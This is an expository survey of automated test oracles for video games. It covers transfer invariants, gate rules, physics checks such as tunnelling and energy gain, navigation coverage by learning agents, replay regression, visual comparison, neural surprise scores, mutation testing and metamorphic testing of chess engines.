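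Suppose player A has 100 coins and player B has 50, and A gives B 30. The game first adds 30 to B's coins and then subtracts 30 from A's. If A disconnects between the two steps, A still has 100 and B now has 80, so the pair have gained 30 coins. They can repeat this as often as they like.

To prevent this, programmers have to consider everything that might interrupt a transfer, including events outside the game world, such as a network failure. Whatever the cause, the check raises an alarm if one player's side of the transfer goes through and the other's doesn't follow within a time limit T. DeLap and colleagues suggest setting T according to how often the game saves its state.

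They tested the rule on SimMUD, a simple role-playing game from their own research, and the monitor caught a player who interrupted a transfer to keep the money. Their script assumed that transfers never overlap, which wouldn't be true on a busy server. They also left open whether temporal logic can express enough of a game's rules and whether the method can handle large numbers of players and objects.

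A transfer of in-game money is easy to check because it should never change the total. Damage in a fight is harder to check because it may depend on armour, distance and a dozen bonuses. A check that recalculates the exact damage reimplements the game's own code and can have bugs of its own. A looser check, such as "damage is between 0 and 500", is easy to write but misses small errors.

DeLap and colleagues also propose measuring how quickly each player's wealth grows and raising an alarm when the rate exceeds a threshold. This could reveal a duplication trick that nobody has thought of, but it could also flag an honest player who has just sold a rare sword.

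### Constraints and a map of the story

Designers can also describe the intended course of a whole game. Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019), in *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*, ask the developer for a scenario graph, a diagram whose points are stages of the story and whose arrows are actions that lead from one stage to another. In their simplest game, the player picks up a key and then goes through a door. The oracle compares the running game with the graph. If the player wins without the key while the door is still in place, no arrow in the graph matches what happened.

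The graph has no information about walls, so the developer adds constraints. For example, the character must never overlap a wall, and if it dies, it must have touched fire. The oracle doesn't check for visual glitches.

The researchers built three small grid games with 12 levels and planted 45 bugs by removing, reordering or adding lines in the games' rules. Fifteen people tested the games, producing 427 recorded runs. The researchers compared these testers with several kinds of agent. "Synthetic" agents followed routes through the scenario graph but also tried actions that should have no effect, such as attacking the key or walking into walls. "Human-like" agents learned their goals from recordings of the human testers.

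Together, the human testers found all the bugs in the middle-sized game and 90% in each of the other two. In the smallest game, the best synthetic and human-like agents found every bug. The best human-like agents were about 10% behind the human testers in the middle-sized game and further behind in the largest. No human tester found all the bugs alone, and the better synthetic agent did better than most individual testers.

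An agent that followed only the intended routes found just over 40% of the bugs in the middle-sized game. The synthetic agents did better in every game, so it helped to try actions that should have no effect. These percentages compare ways of playing, but they are weak evidence of how good the oracle is, because the researchers both planted the bugs and supplied the oracle's model and constraints. A bug that no constraint covered was therefore less likely than in a real game.

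### Wrong rules, exceptions and changes

A rule can also be wrong. In *NetHack*, an old and very complicated dungeon game, van Schie (2023), in *Using Intelligent Agent for Automated Testing of Computer Games*, monitored nine conditions that should always hold. During a long session, the monitor reported that play had broken three of them, and none of the three reports revealed a bug in the game:

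- The dungeon level should never go down. But players are free to return to an earlier level, for instance to collect food.
- The score should never fall. But the software connecting the agent to the game supplied a different score, with a penalty for turns in which nothing changed.
- The player should move only to a neighbouring square. But *NetHack* has traps that teleport the player across the level.

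None of these reports identified a real bug, although van Schie points out that they exposed mistaken assumptions about the game. The results are weak evidence of how many real bugs such rules might detect, because the agent ran only about 14% of *NetHack*'s code.

The movement rule also shows how exceptions build up. It already had one for moving between levels and needed another for teleporter traps. Van Schie couldn't add the second because the monitor couldn't read the game's data on traps. Exceptions can also hide bugs. A rule that ignores every sudden movement near a trap will miss a real movement bug there.

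A correct rule can become wrong when the game changes. If a designer adds a deadly pit to one of Ariyurek and colleagues' games, the rule that a character dies only after touching fire no longer holds, and every fall into the pit produces a false alarm until someone changes the rule. If a new bomb can kill two enemies at once, a check that each attack adds one kill needs changing too. In a less clear case from Eidos-Montréal, a test failed because someone had moved a switch and the agent's action no longer operated it. A person has to decide whether the new position is a mistake or the test is out of date.

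If testers get many such false alarms, they may start to ignore the monitor or turn rules off. Somebody also has to maintain the rules along with the game, which takes the most work early in development, when the design changes most.

A language model can write some of the checks. In *GameGen-Verifier*, Jia, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested 100 browser games that language models had generated from written descriptions. Another model turned each description into small checks, each with a starting situation, a few actions and an expected result. To check a boss fight, for example, the system changes the game's variables to make the boss appear, instead of playing through the game to reach it. The verdicts matched human judgements in up to 92.2% of cases, compared with 58.8% for an agent that had to reach each situation by playing.

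This works when a detailed description exists and the system can change the game's variables freely, which is relatively easy in a browser game. A model that reads only the description can't supply a rule missing from it. If the design itself is wrong, the check will enforce the mistake.

### A rule for the lift

Suppose the normal route through the level with the lift passes through a gate. The rule that would catch the bug is that the player never reaches the exit without passing the gate:

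G(name = ReachExit → gatePassed = true)

The game sets gatePassed to false when the level starts and to true when the player goes through the gate. After the lift pushes the character through the wall, gatePassed is still false, so the monitor raises an alarm when the level ends at 12 seconds. The alarm doesn't identify the lift as the cause, but the recorded run shows how the player got there. Unlike a minimum finishing time, the rule also catches a player who goes through the wall and then wanders for a minute.

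The rule is short, but people may never think to write it. When the designer built the level, the wall seemed to block every other route, so a rule about the gate would have looked redundant. DeLap and colleagues describe a similar oversight with a castle whose door opens only with a special spell. The original designer never had to state that players must enter by the door, but the castle's windows are standard objects, and a later update might make all windows breakable or add a ladder that reaches them.

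In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) built a test level in which one wall didn't block movement, and rewarded an agent for getting closer to its goals. The agent learned to walk through the wall. A person acted as the oracle by spotting the shortcut on a map of where the agent had been. A rule requiring the agent to use the intended entrance could have flagged those runs automatically.

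The gate rule also has exceptions. If a player dies beyond the gate and restarts from a checkpoint there, the game must not reset gatePassed, or the check will flag a legitimate finish as a bug. In a game with 40 levels, someone must also mark the required gates in each level, but a single "for all" rule can then check them all.

Designers can instead demonstrate the intended route. In *CCPT*, Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022) gave agents six demonstrations of how to reach each of four places in a large 3D level with planted bugs. The system rewarded the agents for imitating the demonstrations and for exploring, then highlighted runs that reached the same place by an unfamiliar route. These agents found 13 bugs, and the system highlighted all of them. Agents that only explored found 10, of which the system highlighted 3.

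This saves writing a rule, but someone still has to demonstrate each area, and the system can miss bugs far from the demonstrated routes. It also detects unusual routes without determining whether the designer intended them. In a test on a *Doom*-style shooter level, for example, one of the runs the system highlighted used a hidden path.

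## How can physics and level geometry be checked?

The gate rule catches the lift bug only if somebody thinks to write it for that level. Other checks rely on facts about movement that hold in nearly every level. For example, a walking character can't cover a metre in an instant, and two solid objects can't be in the same place. A programmer can write these checks once and run them throughout the game, but often has to adjust the limits from place to place.

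### How stepwise physics produces errors

In *Continuous Collision*, Catto (2013) compares games to flip books, which show movement as a series of still pictures. A physics engine, the part of a game that moves objects and handles collisions, likewise advances the world in steps, often 60 per second. At each step it moves every object and looks for overlaps, so it can miss anything that happens between two steps.

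Suppose a small projectile flies at 90 m/s towards a wall 0.5 m thick. If the engine runs 60 physics steps per second, the projectile advances 90 / 60 = 1.5 m per step. If it is 0.6 m in front of the wall at one step, it is 0.4 m behind the wall at the next. It doesn't overlap the wall at either step, so the engine misses the collision, an error programmers call tunnelling.

The error is also intermittent. The wall is a third as thick as the distance a shot travels in one step, so about one shot in three lands inside the wall and collides normally. A tester who fires once may see nothing wrong. The engine is certain to detect a very small object hitting the wall only at speeds up to 0.5 × 60 = 30 m/s.

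Godot's *Troubleshooting physics issues*, a page in the manual of a free game engine, suggests using thicker collision shapes or running more steps per second, though more steps take more processor time. Another remedy is continuous collision detection, which checks whether two objects would touch between steps but is also slower. According to Unity's *Discrete collision detection*, checking only at each step is the default and needs by far the least computation.

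Fixes for missed collisions can introduce new bugs. The manual of Box2D, a physics engine for two-dimensional games, describes speculative collision, which prepares for a contact before two bodies touch. Catto warns that if the predicted contact is wrong, an object may seem to hit an invisible wall. He also accepts that his own method misses certain glancing collisions, which in his experience nobody notices in games.

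Even when an engine finds an overlap, it may correct the overlap badly. Many engines push two overlapping objects apart by the shortest route. If a lift shoves a character more than halfway through a wall, such an engine pushes the character out on the far side. If the engine pushes the objects apart too quickly, one of them flies off.

### Leaving the playable area

The cheapest geometry check compares the player's coordinates with fixed limits:

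x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max, and the same for the other two axes

A test can check that each character's position stays between a minimum and a maximum on all three axes. These six comparisons take almost no time. The lower limit on height, set a little below the deepest terrain, catches a player who falls out of the world. It also raises false alarms when a player falls into a pit that is meant to be fatal, or when a game stores unused characters below the map. The check misses a player who falls through an upstairs floor and lands in the cellar, because the cellar is inside the limits.

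An exact test of whether the player is inside the level takes much more computation. In a convex room, such as a box, the player is inside if they are on the inner side of every wall. This test fails for an L-shaped corridor, where a player in one arm can be on the outer side of a wall of the other arm.

A general method is to draw a line from the player to a distant point and count the surfaces it crosses. The player is inside the level if the count is odd and outside if it is even. In a level of a million triangles, a simple version needs 60 million tests per second for one player. Programmers can sort the triangles into a search tree so that each line needs far fewer tests, but they have to update the tree whenever a door, lift or bridge moves. The method also assumes that the level is a closed surface. Many levels have gaps where players never look, and a line through a gap gives the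 wrong count.

One compromise is to approximate the level with a few dozen boxes and run the exact test only when the player leaves all of them.

### Overlapping solids

The overlap depth of two balls is the sum of their radii minus the distance between their centres. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023), a study that tests physics engines, gives the equivalent condition for two balls of equal radius r, which is that their centres must be at least 2r apart. A practical check reports only overlaps deeper than a tolerance, say 2 cm, because engines often let resting objects sink into each other slightly.

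Many false alarms come from overlaps that designers made on purpose, such as a rock with its base buried in the ground. Other reports are correct but unimportant. For example, *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked the physics of simulated robot tasks and found that 650 of the 2,000 stored starting positions in one collection placed objects inside the floor or a table. The engine pushed these objects out before the robot acted, and the robot's success rate barely changed.

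Checking for overlaps depends on colliders, the invisible shapes that an engine uses to detect collisions. If a wall has no collider, the engine detects no overlap when a character walks through it. A test of the level itself can find this fault before anyone plays. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), which evaluates language models on game-development tasks, tests whether an object's colliders cover enough of a reference volume. A similar test could compare every visible wall with its collider, though it would also report secret passages and waterfalls that players are supposed to walk through.

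The engine's measurement of overlap can be wrong too. Zhou and colleagues studied a task in which a robot puts a can into a basket, simulated with PhysX, an engine that many games also use. In 99 faulty events, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between the can and the basket. The researchers traced 35 of the episodes and found that the parts were a median of 15 mm apart. An overlap check that relied on PhysX would have reported a collision that never happened, although the report would still have led a programmer to a real bug.

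### Moving too far in one step

A speed check compares the player's position at two successive steps:

distance moved ≤ maximum speed × length of a step

In the lift example, suppose the character can run at up to 8 m/s and the game runs at 60 steps per second. The character can then move at most 8 / 60, or about 0.13 m, per step. If the lift pushes the character 1.2 m through the wall in one step, the distance is nine times the limit and the check reports it. Unlike the gate rule, the check identifies when the bug happened, and it needs no information about the route.

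A monitor that enforces a speed limit also flags every legitimate teleport, respawn and cutscene that moves the player. The game can report each of these movements and its destination to the monitor, which then ignores only the reported movements. Falling needs its own limit, because a character that falls freely for one second reaches 9.8 m/s.

The monitor also has to measure movement at every physics step. If a slow computer draws only 10 frames per second, six physics steps pass between frames, and a character running normally covers 0.8 m in that time. A check that compared this distance with the 0.13 m limit would wrongly report a bug.

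The check can miss a slower push. If the lift moved the character the same 1.2 m over ten steps, each step would cover 0.12 m, just under the limit. A better check draws a line between the two positions and reports any line that passes through a solid wall. This works at any speed, but it needs a collider on the wall and still flags teleporters.

### Energy from nowhere

An object shouldn't gain energy unless something supplies it. Its kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, and falling from a height h adds at most mgh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. An object dropped from rest should therefore reach at most √(2gh), or about 2 m/s after a fall of 20 cm. If it moves at 20 m/s and nothing else has pushed it, the game's physics is probably wrong.

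That is roughly what happened to the can. In one episode, its speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s in a single step while the robot wasn't touching it. PhysX had detected the false overlap and tried to remove it within one step of 4 milliseconds. Removing a 21.5 mm overlap in that time requires a speed of about 5.4 m/s, and some cans left much faster. For one of the robot-control programs tested, the benchmark counted 21 episodes with such an ejection as failures and another 16 as successes, since an ejected can may land back in the basket.

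Zhou and colleagues built a monitor, SimuGuard, that looks for such events in three stages:

1. It finds an object that has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, then abruptly changes velocity and travels at least 4 cm.
2. It discards the event unless the object's top speed is more than 1.5 times what its fall could explain.
3. It discards the event if the robot could have passed the movement on through another object, for example by shoving a basket with bread inside.

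Five robotics engineers then judged clips without knowing where they came from. On the can task, they agreed with 37 of 40 reports, a precision of 92.5%. On two other collections of tasks, only 26% and 30% of the checked reports were real, though the monitor used the same thresholds throughout. In the second collection, keeping only the reports with deep contacts raised precision to 65% but discarded 29% of the real faults. The monitor seems to miss few faults in these two collections, since people found only one in 200 unflagged episodes.

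A game has many more legitimate sources of energy than a robot's workbench. Explosions, jump pads and engines all add energy, and most characters jump because a script sets their speed, without any simulated muscles. A monitor needs a list of these sources, or it will report every jump as a bug.

Momentum, an object's mass multiplied by its velocity, gives a related check. When two objects collide and nothing else pushes them, their total momentum should stay the same. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that simulate 3D scenes, allows a 5% change in such collisions. It also tests whether the acceleration of falling objects is within 5% of g, the acceleration due to gravity. These tolerances work because each scene has a label for what should happen, which a monitor in an open game lacks. For example, when a ball falls on a trampoline, the first rebound must reach between 60%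 and 95% of the starting height.

Testing whether unsupported objects fall could still be valuable. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 500 clips of physics failures, mostly from games, by type. Gravity faults made up 40%, including 22% in which an object hung or drifted in the air. Objects passing through each other made up 13.2%, and sudden jumps in position only 1.2%. The clips came largely from YouTube and Reddit, so they probably overrepresent bugs that look funny. Even so, they suggest that the falling test would catch more of what players notice than a speed check would. It would need exceptions for birds, balloons and floating islands.

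### Places nobody should reach

A navigation mesh is the map of walkable surfaces that a game engine uses to plan movement. Testers can check level geometry by comparing the mesh with the places agents have visited. If an agent stands somewhere that the mesh marks as unreachable, there may be a hole in a wall. If no agent ever visits a place the mesh marks as reachable, something may be blocking the way.

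Both checks produce false alarms. Developers make navigation meshes mainly for computer-controlled characters, which seldom climb on tables, so a player standing on a table is off the mesh even though there is no bug. Ubisoft's *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in AAA Video Games* notes that jetpacks, grappling hooks and double jumps also complicate these meshes. Agents may also fail to visit a place because they played badly, not because of a bug.

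An agent that plans its route with the navigation mesh is also poorly suited to finding errors in it. Bergdahl and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts (EA) compared learning agents with a scripted one that followed the mesh. The scripted agent never found the wall without a collider, because the mesh treated the wall as solid. Another of their four test environments had five places where a player would get stuck. Agents that entered one stayed there until time ran out, so their final positions formed clusters on a map. As with the wall, people had to look at the map to recognise the fault.

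EA's next study automated part of this recognition. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a map 500 m long and 500 m wide with lifts, climbable walls and difficult sequences of jumps. They ran 320 agents at once and rewarded them for visiting unfamiliar places. A position counted as new if it was more than 5 m from every known one. The reward for a place that agents had visited N times was:

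R = 0.5 × (1 − N / 500)

The reward fell to zero after 500 visits, which led the agents to explore elsewhere. Without a navigation mesh, they covered 90% of the map in about 24 hours, while agents that acted at random reached only the easy areas.

Before training, a designer could draw a boundary around the area that agents should explore and mark regions of interest inside it, including ones that players should never enter. The system saved an agent's path only when it crossed one of these borders at an unfamiliar point. This saved storage and also worked as an oracle, since any path out of the playable area was suspicious. The researchers had planted some faults, but the agents found others too:

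| Fault | Planted? | How the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Wall segment with no collider | Yes | A saved path crossed the boundary |
| Gap where the engine threw stuck characters into the sky | No | A saved path crossed the boundary |
| Slope that let agents climb a platform without its lift | No | A person examined a route built from the agents' movements |
| Surfaces that froze the player | Yes | Unusually many sessions ended there |
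| Gap between platforms where agents got stuck | No | Unusually many sessions ended there |

In the first two cases, the border check selected the path automatically, but a person had to look at it in the game to find the cause. The slope required more human judgement, because the platform was a legitimate destination and only the route was wrong. Gordillo and colleagues also marked two regions that should have been unreachable, and the agents got into one of them.

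The check for stuck players found every planted trap, but it can't distinguish a fault from a deliberate trap, and the map had one area designed to hold anyone who fell in. The study shows that the checks can find real oversights. However, the researchers don't report how many of the saved paths were false alarms, so it's unclear how much work the checks would create for a studio.

Later research has often focused on reaching more places in a game. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) found in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* that several cooperating agents covered more of a 3D game than one agent, on three measures.

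Developers can also prevent some of these faults. Casey Muratori wrote a tool called Walk Monster for the puzzle game *The Witness*, which explored the map to find places where players could get stranded or stuck. *Killing the Walk Monster* (Muratori, 2018) describes a replacement for the game's movement system, designed to be provably robust.

### Testing the engine by comparing runs

A few physical situations have exact solutions that a tester can compare with the engine's results. For example, a box sliding down a slope of angle θ, with friction coefficient μ, has acceleration g(sin θ − μ cos θ), which is about 3.2 m/s² at 30 degrees with μ = 0.2. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) uses seven tests based on exact solutions like this one. It argues that measures such as a robot's success at a task don't separate simulator errors from other causes.

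No formula gives the final positions of forty crates that fall down a staircase. Metamorphic testing can check the simulation without one by comparing two runs whose inputs differ in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, moving the staircase and the crates 10 km east should shift every crate's final position by the same distance and change nothing else.

This test can reveal errors caused by rounding, which Godot's manual warns makes physics unreliable far from the centre of the world. Many engines store positions as 32-bit numbers, which can only represent points about 1 mm apart at 10 km from the centre, while the gaps near the centre are thousands of times smaller.

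It is hard to decide how closely the runs should agree. Crates on a staircase amplify tiny differences, so one crate might land a metre away without any bug worth fixing. The test works better with a single sliding box. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026), which applies metamorphic testing to neural networks that imitate physics simulations, states a tolerance for each relation.

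Xiao and colleagues also compared pairs of runs, though they call their method fuzzing, which means testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs. They check that different starting states do not lead to the same end state. Their tool, PhyFu, runs a simulation, changes the starting state slightly, and then adjusts the change to make the second run end like the first. It reports an error if the end states are nearly identical but the starting states are clearly different. The check is unreliable when there is friction, since two pucks can start in different places and slide to a stop at the same spot. It also requires a system without randomness or chaos. Few whole games meet these conditions, so the method suits tests of the engine alone.

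In 80,000 tests of four physics engines, PhyFu found 5,932 inputs that produced errors. Of these, 341 showed no obvious fault and may be false alarms. Many of the others involve gradients, values that help robots learn but are rarely needed in games. Some of the bugs would matter in a game, though. When several objects collided at once, the Nimble engine applied each push twice, which doubled the total momentum. Google's Brax engine checked for contacts only at the end of each step, the same weakness that causes tunnelling.

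Someone still has to think of the relations. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) describes finding suitable relations as a practical challenge in new fields, and it uses language models to derive them from a simulation's written specification. For games, relations have an advantage over physical laws because they can hold even when the physics is deliberately unrealistic. A level with moon gravity fails a test that objects fall at 9.8 m/s² but passes the test of moving everything east. The level with the lift also passes the second test if the character goes through the wall in both runs, so the test misses that bug.

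## Can another version of the game serve as the standard?

The staircase test in the previous section compares two runs of one physics engine, so testers don't need to know where the crates should land. They can compare whole versions of a game in the same way. If players have accepted last week's build, its behaviour can serve as the standard for this week's, without anyone having to write rules that describe it.

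### Replaying play on an older build

Replaying the same inputs on an older and a newer build can reveal changes that no rule covers. If opening a chest gave 50 coins last week and gives 40 today, the comparison shows the difference.

*Regression Testing of Massively Multiplayer Online Role-Playing Games* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to a commercial game at NetEase. The company made three internal versions of each of its big online games every day, with hundreds of code changes. One of them, *Justice*, had more than 15,000 quests and about 30 professional testers, who could check little beyond the main story.

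In one method, an agent plays the new version first. The system then repeats the agent's actions one by one in the old version until the two games reach different states or the old game doesn't allow an action. The remaining actions are no longer useful, so the agent plays the rest of the old version using its own strategy. The agent earns rewards for completing the task, reaching unfamiliar states and finding differences between the versions.

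The researchers had to decide what counts as the same state. An online game contains wandering monsters and chatter that differ in every session, so they removed details irrelevant to the task and grouped numbers such as health into ranges. This filters out many meaningless differences but can hide bugs. If a potion restores three health points too few and health stays in the same range, the two states count as the same.

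Wu and colleagues tested the method on one task with seven regression bugs, which are bugs introduced by an update. A random agent visited the most states but found few differences between the versions, because it spent much of its time in places unrelated to the task. Agents rewarded for both variety and progress found more of the bugs.

The differences only guided the agent, however. The system identified bugs by checking for crashes and for states that didn't change within a time limit. It could detect that a quest now gave a different reward, but not whether the new reward was wrong.

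### How one random number spoils the comparison

Games take random numbers from a generator, which produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called a seed. Testers can make a game repeatable by using the same seed every time. But this works only while the game uses the numbers in the same order.

Suppose a game drops fruit from random points along the top of the screen, where horizontal positions run from −240 to 240. The game's random number generator produces 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, and each fruit's position is set by the next number. A programmer then adds a decorative sparkle that uses one number before the first fruit appears.

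| | Old build | New build |
|---|---|---|
| Sparkle | none | takes 0.2 |
| First fruit | −144 | 96 |
| Second fruit | 96 | −48 |
| Third fruit | −48 | 192 |
| Fourth fruit | 192 | 0 |

Every fruit has moved, though the code for fruit hasn't changed. A recorded test that moves the bowl to −144 now misses the first fruit, and a check on the fruit's exact position fails too. The programmer could give the sparkle its own generator, but somebody would have to do this for every such effect.

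In *Neuroevolution-Based Generation of Tests and Oracles for Games*, Patric Feldmeier and Gordon Fraser measured how much code coverage recorded tests lose when a game's random seed changes. They trained neural networks to play small Scratch games, recorded the networks' inputs, and replayed them with new seeds. On average, the replays covered about 8 percentage points less of the code than the original runs. In *BrainGame*, the replays covered only 24% of the code, while networks that could react to the new situation covered 96%.

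### Comparing pictures

Randomness causes the same problem for screenshots. In snapshot testing, a person approves a set of screenshots, a program compares later ones with them, and a person reviews any that differ too much. *Automatically Detecting Visual Bugs in HTML5 &lt;canvas&gt; Games* (Macklon, Antoszko and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a browser game in which a Viking catches logs. A bug leaves a log missing from his shoulders, but the random positions of other objects change more of the picture than the missing log does.

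Their alternative is to compare each object with the art file that it comes from:

1. The system pauses drawing and saves a screenshot together with the game's own list of objects, which gives each one's art file, position, size and rotation.
2. It resizes and rotates the art file as the list specifies and places it on a blank image at the listed position.
3. It cuts the same object out of the screenshot and masks any part that another object covers.
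4. It measures how similar the two images are and reports a bug if they differ by more than a set threshold.

Since the list and the screenshot come from the same moment, it doesn't matter where the game put the Viking. The method also needs no approved screenshots, so a designer can rearrange the scene without invalidating the test.

Macklon and colleagues planted 24 visual bugs in a game they had built and tested each one ten times. Snapshot testing detected the bugs in 44.6% of runs at best, and it detected an invisible Viking in only one of ten runs. The new method detected every bug in every run with three of its four similarity measures. The fourth, which counts exactly matching pixels, reached 75% and missed six bugs in every run, most of them in the background.

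These figures, which the researchers call accuracy, are recall, because they count only runs that contained a bug. The researchers used ten runs without bugs to set the thresholds so that none of those runs raised a false alarm. Another game would need its own thresholds, and they might not separate good images from bad ones as clearly. The researchers also planted most of the bugs by altering an art file during play, then compared the result with the original file, so these bugs produced the same mismatch that the method looks for.

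The method assumes that the list of objects is right. If the lift pushes a character through a wall, the list contains the new position and the game draws the character there correctly, so the images match and the method misses the bug.

A program that could interpret what screenshots show might ignore harmless differences between them. But Luo and colleagues report that the best model on VideoGameQA-Bench, a 2025 set of tests for models that process images and text, was only 45.2% accurate at this kind of comparison.

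### Comparing how a trained network plays

Feldmeier and Fraser's testing tool, Neatest, avoids exact comparison by checking how a trained player responds to the game. In *FruitCatching*, one of its test games, the player moves a bowl to catch falling fruit and must go 30 seconds without dropping an apple.

Neatest starts with a population of 300 simple networks. Each takes in facts such as the positions of objects and the distances between them, and outputs actions such as key presses. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT keeps the networks that get closest to a chosen statement in the game's code, then combines them and alters their connections and the strength of those connections. A network becomes a test once it reaches the statement in ten runs with different random numbers. Some statements run only when the player wins, so the networks have to learn to play.

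To turn a network into an oracle, Neatest runs it 100 times on a trusted version of the game. At each step it records the activation of every hidden node, a number that the network computes between its inputs and its outputs. It then runs the network on the version under test and calculates how unusual each new activation is:

f(a) = (1/n) × Σ K(a − aᵢ)

surprise(a) = −log f(a)

Here a is the new activation, a₁ to aₙ are the n recorded ones for the same node and step, and K is a narrow bell curve. The first line places a bell curve on each recorded value and averages the curves, giving a density that is high where recorded values cluster and tiny far from them. The second line turns tiny densities into large scores. This measure is called likelihood-based surprise adequacy.

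For example, suppose all the recorded activations are very close to 0 and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.05. With natural logarithms, an activation of 0.1 has a surprise of about 0, and an activation of 0.5 has a surprise of about 48. Neatest reports a bug if any node's surprise exceeds 30 at any step. If a node had the same activation in all 100 trusted runs, any surprise above zero is enough for a report. Neatest also reports a bug if the network gains inputs or outputs, which happens when new objects or controls appear in the game.

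In *FruitCatching*, one hidden node responds mainly to the horizontal distance between the bowl and the apple. A trained network keeps the bowl under the apple, so 50 steps into the game this node's activation is usually near zero, wherever the apple appeared. Feldmeier and Fraser made two faulty versions, one where the bowl couldn't move left and one where it couldn't move right. The network could no longer follow the apple, and the node's surprise values were 50 and 102. Both are above the threshold, so Neatest reported both faults. An apple in an unfamiliar place doesn't cause an alarm by itself, because the network can still catch it.

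### Testing the oracle with mutants

Feldmeier and Fraser used mutation testing to measure how well this works in general. A tester makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than". A test "kills" a mutant by detecting the change, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. This method produces thousands of artificial bugs with little effort, but some changes have no effect and others produce a game that a person would consider equally good.

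The evaluation of Neatest applied eight kinds of change to 25 Scratch games, producing 243,835 mutants. Neatest detected an average of 65.62% of the mutants per game. The evaluation also measured false alarms by running the networks on the unmodified games with new random numbers. Neatest wrongly reported a bug in an average of 19.70% of these runs, although the median rate per game was 10%.

Two games account for much of the gap. In *Dragons* and *FinalFight*, Neatest raised a false alarm in 99% and 97% of runs, because so many objects varied that 100 trusted runs didn't cover the full range of normal play. Its 98% mutation score on *Dragons* is therefore not evidence that it can detect bugs, since it also flagged nearly every correct run. Without these two games, the average false-alarm rate is about 13% and the average mutation score about 63%.

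The results varied widely among the other games. In *Frogger*, Neatest killed 93% of mutants and raised false alarms in only 2% of runs. In *CityDefender*, it killed 12%, which Feldmeier and Fraser attribute to poorly trained networks. A network that plays badly may never reach the changed code, and if it does, its activations may hardly differ.

Detection also depended on the kind of change. Neatest caught over 99% of mutants in which a control responded to the wrong key, partly because the network's outputs changed with the controls. It did worst on mutants missing a single block of code, since many blocks produce only visual effects that the network has no input for.

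Every mutant counts as a bug in this experiment, and the correct games contain no changes. In a real update, developers change many things on purpose. If a designer makes the apples fall faster, the activations may shift just as they would for a bug, and the false-alarm rate of 19.70% doesn't include such cases.

### Changing the input in a known way

Metamorphic relations, like the one used in the staircase test, can check a game's rules as well as its physics, and they need only one build. In a fighting game, for instance, swapping the two players' characters and all their inputs should also swap the winner.

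Chess programs are a good test of this idea, because they play better than any person who might check them. Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, tested Stockfish, the strongest publicly available program, on more than 40,000 positions. Stockfish estimates which side is ahead in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers used relations such as these:

- **Mirror:** if the black and white pieces change places, the board turns round and the other player moves next, the advantage should be the same size but belong to the other side.
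- **Better piece:** replacing a player's rook with a queen should not make that player's position worse.
- **Best move:** after Stockfish plays the move it recommends, its estimate should stay about the same.

They allowed small deviations. For two estimates x and y, adjusted so that they should be equal, a violation requires both of these conditions:

|x − y| > ε and |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) > δ

The first condition excludes small differences, and the second excludes differences that hardly matter because one side is winning easily. Stockfish violated every relation in some positions, and the researchers concluded that the method could identify problems in the program.

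Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) and got nearly the same results. About 31% of positions violated the mirror relation with a strict tolerance (ε = 10, δ = 0.05), and about 10% did with a loose one (ε = 100, δ = 0.5). They doubted that these violations were bugs. The original study had let Stockfish search only ten single moves ahead, which four titled players they interviewed considered too few for any purpose. Many of its positions were also random arrangements that would never occur in a game.

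Violations of the mirror relation became more common on the original positions when Stockfish searched 15 and 20 moves ahead. They became much rarer when the researchers combined a depth of 20 with positions from real games. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, every violation disappeared once Stockfish had searched deeply enough. Before that point, the results can be erratic. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish gave White a lead of 0.66 pawns at a depth of 20, but gave Black a lead of 2.17 pawns in the mirrored position. At depths of 19 and 21, the two estimates agreed within a moderate tolerance.

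Martin and colleagues found the cause in Stockfish's code. The program can't examine every sequence of moves, so it skips those that seem unable to improve on what it has already found. Which ones it skips depends on the order in which it considers moves, and turning the board changes that order. When the researchers forced the same order for both boards, over 95% of the differences vanished for random positions at a depth of 10. At a depth of 20, only about 10% vanished completely, although many of the others were small or arose in positions that one side was already winning easily.

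They call this behaviour a feature, because making the order consistent would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. Someone who relies on a shallow search might still object to getting two answers for one position. The relation detected a real inconsistency, but interpreting it required studying the source code. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which applies such relations to language models that evaluate chess positions, cites another study in which both Stockfish and the program Leela Chess Zero violated four similar checks. Those violations need the same scrutiny before anyone counts them as bugs.

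### Deciding which differences are bugs

The main objection to all these comparisons is that they only find differences. A person still has to decide whether the game or the test is wrong, as with a failed rule check. Luo and colleagues recommend storing the build, the starting state, the actions and the expected result with each failure, so that a developer can reproduce the failure and decide which is wrong.

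A full set of tests may take too long to run after every small update. *SAGE* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose which tests to run first. The model extracts labels such as "crafting system" from developers' update notes. *SAGE* gives priority to tests that involve similar actions and objects, and to tests that cover varied interactions in few steps.

The test used *Overcooked Plus*, a remake of a cooking game, and real bugs recorded during development. The table gives the results for the second of two updates.

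| Source of the tests | Distinct bugs triggered | Steps of play |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 35.4 | 185,000 |
| Agent that compares versions, as in Wu and colleagues' method | 38.3 | 185,000 |
| SAGE, top 10% of its tests | 53.7 | 14,405 |
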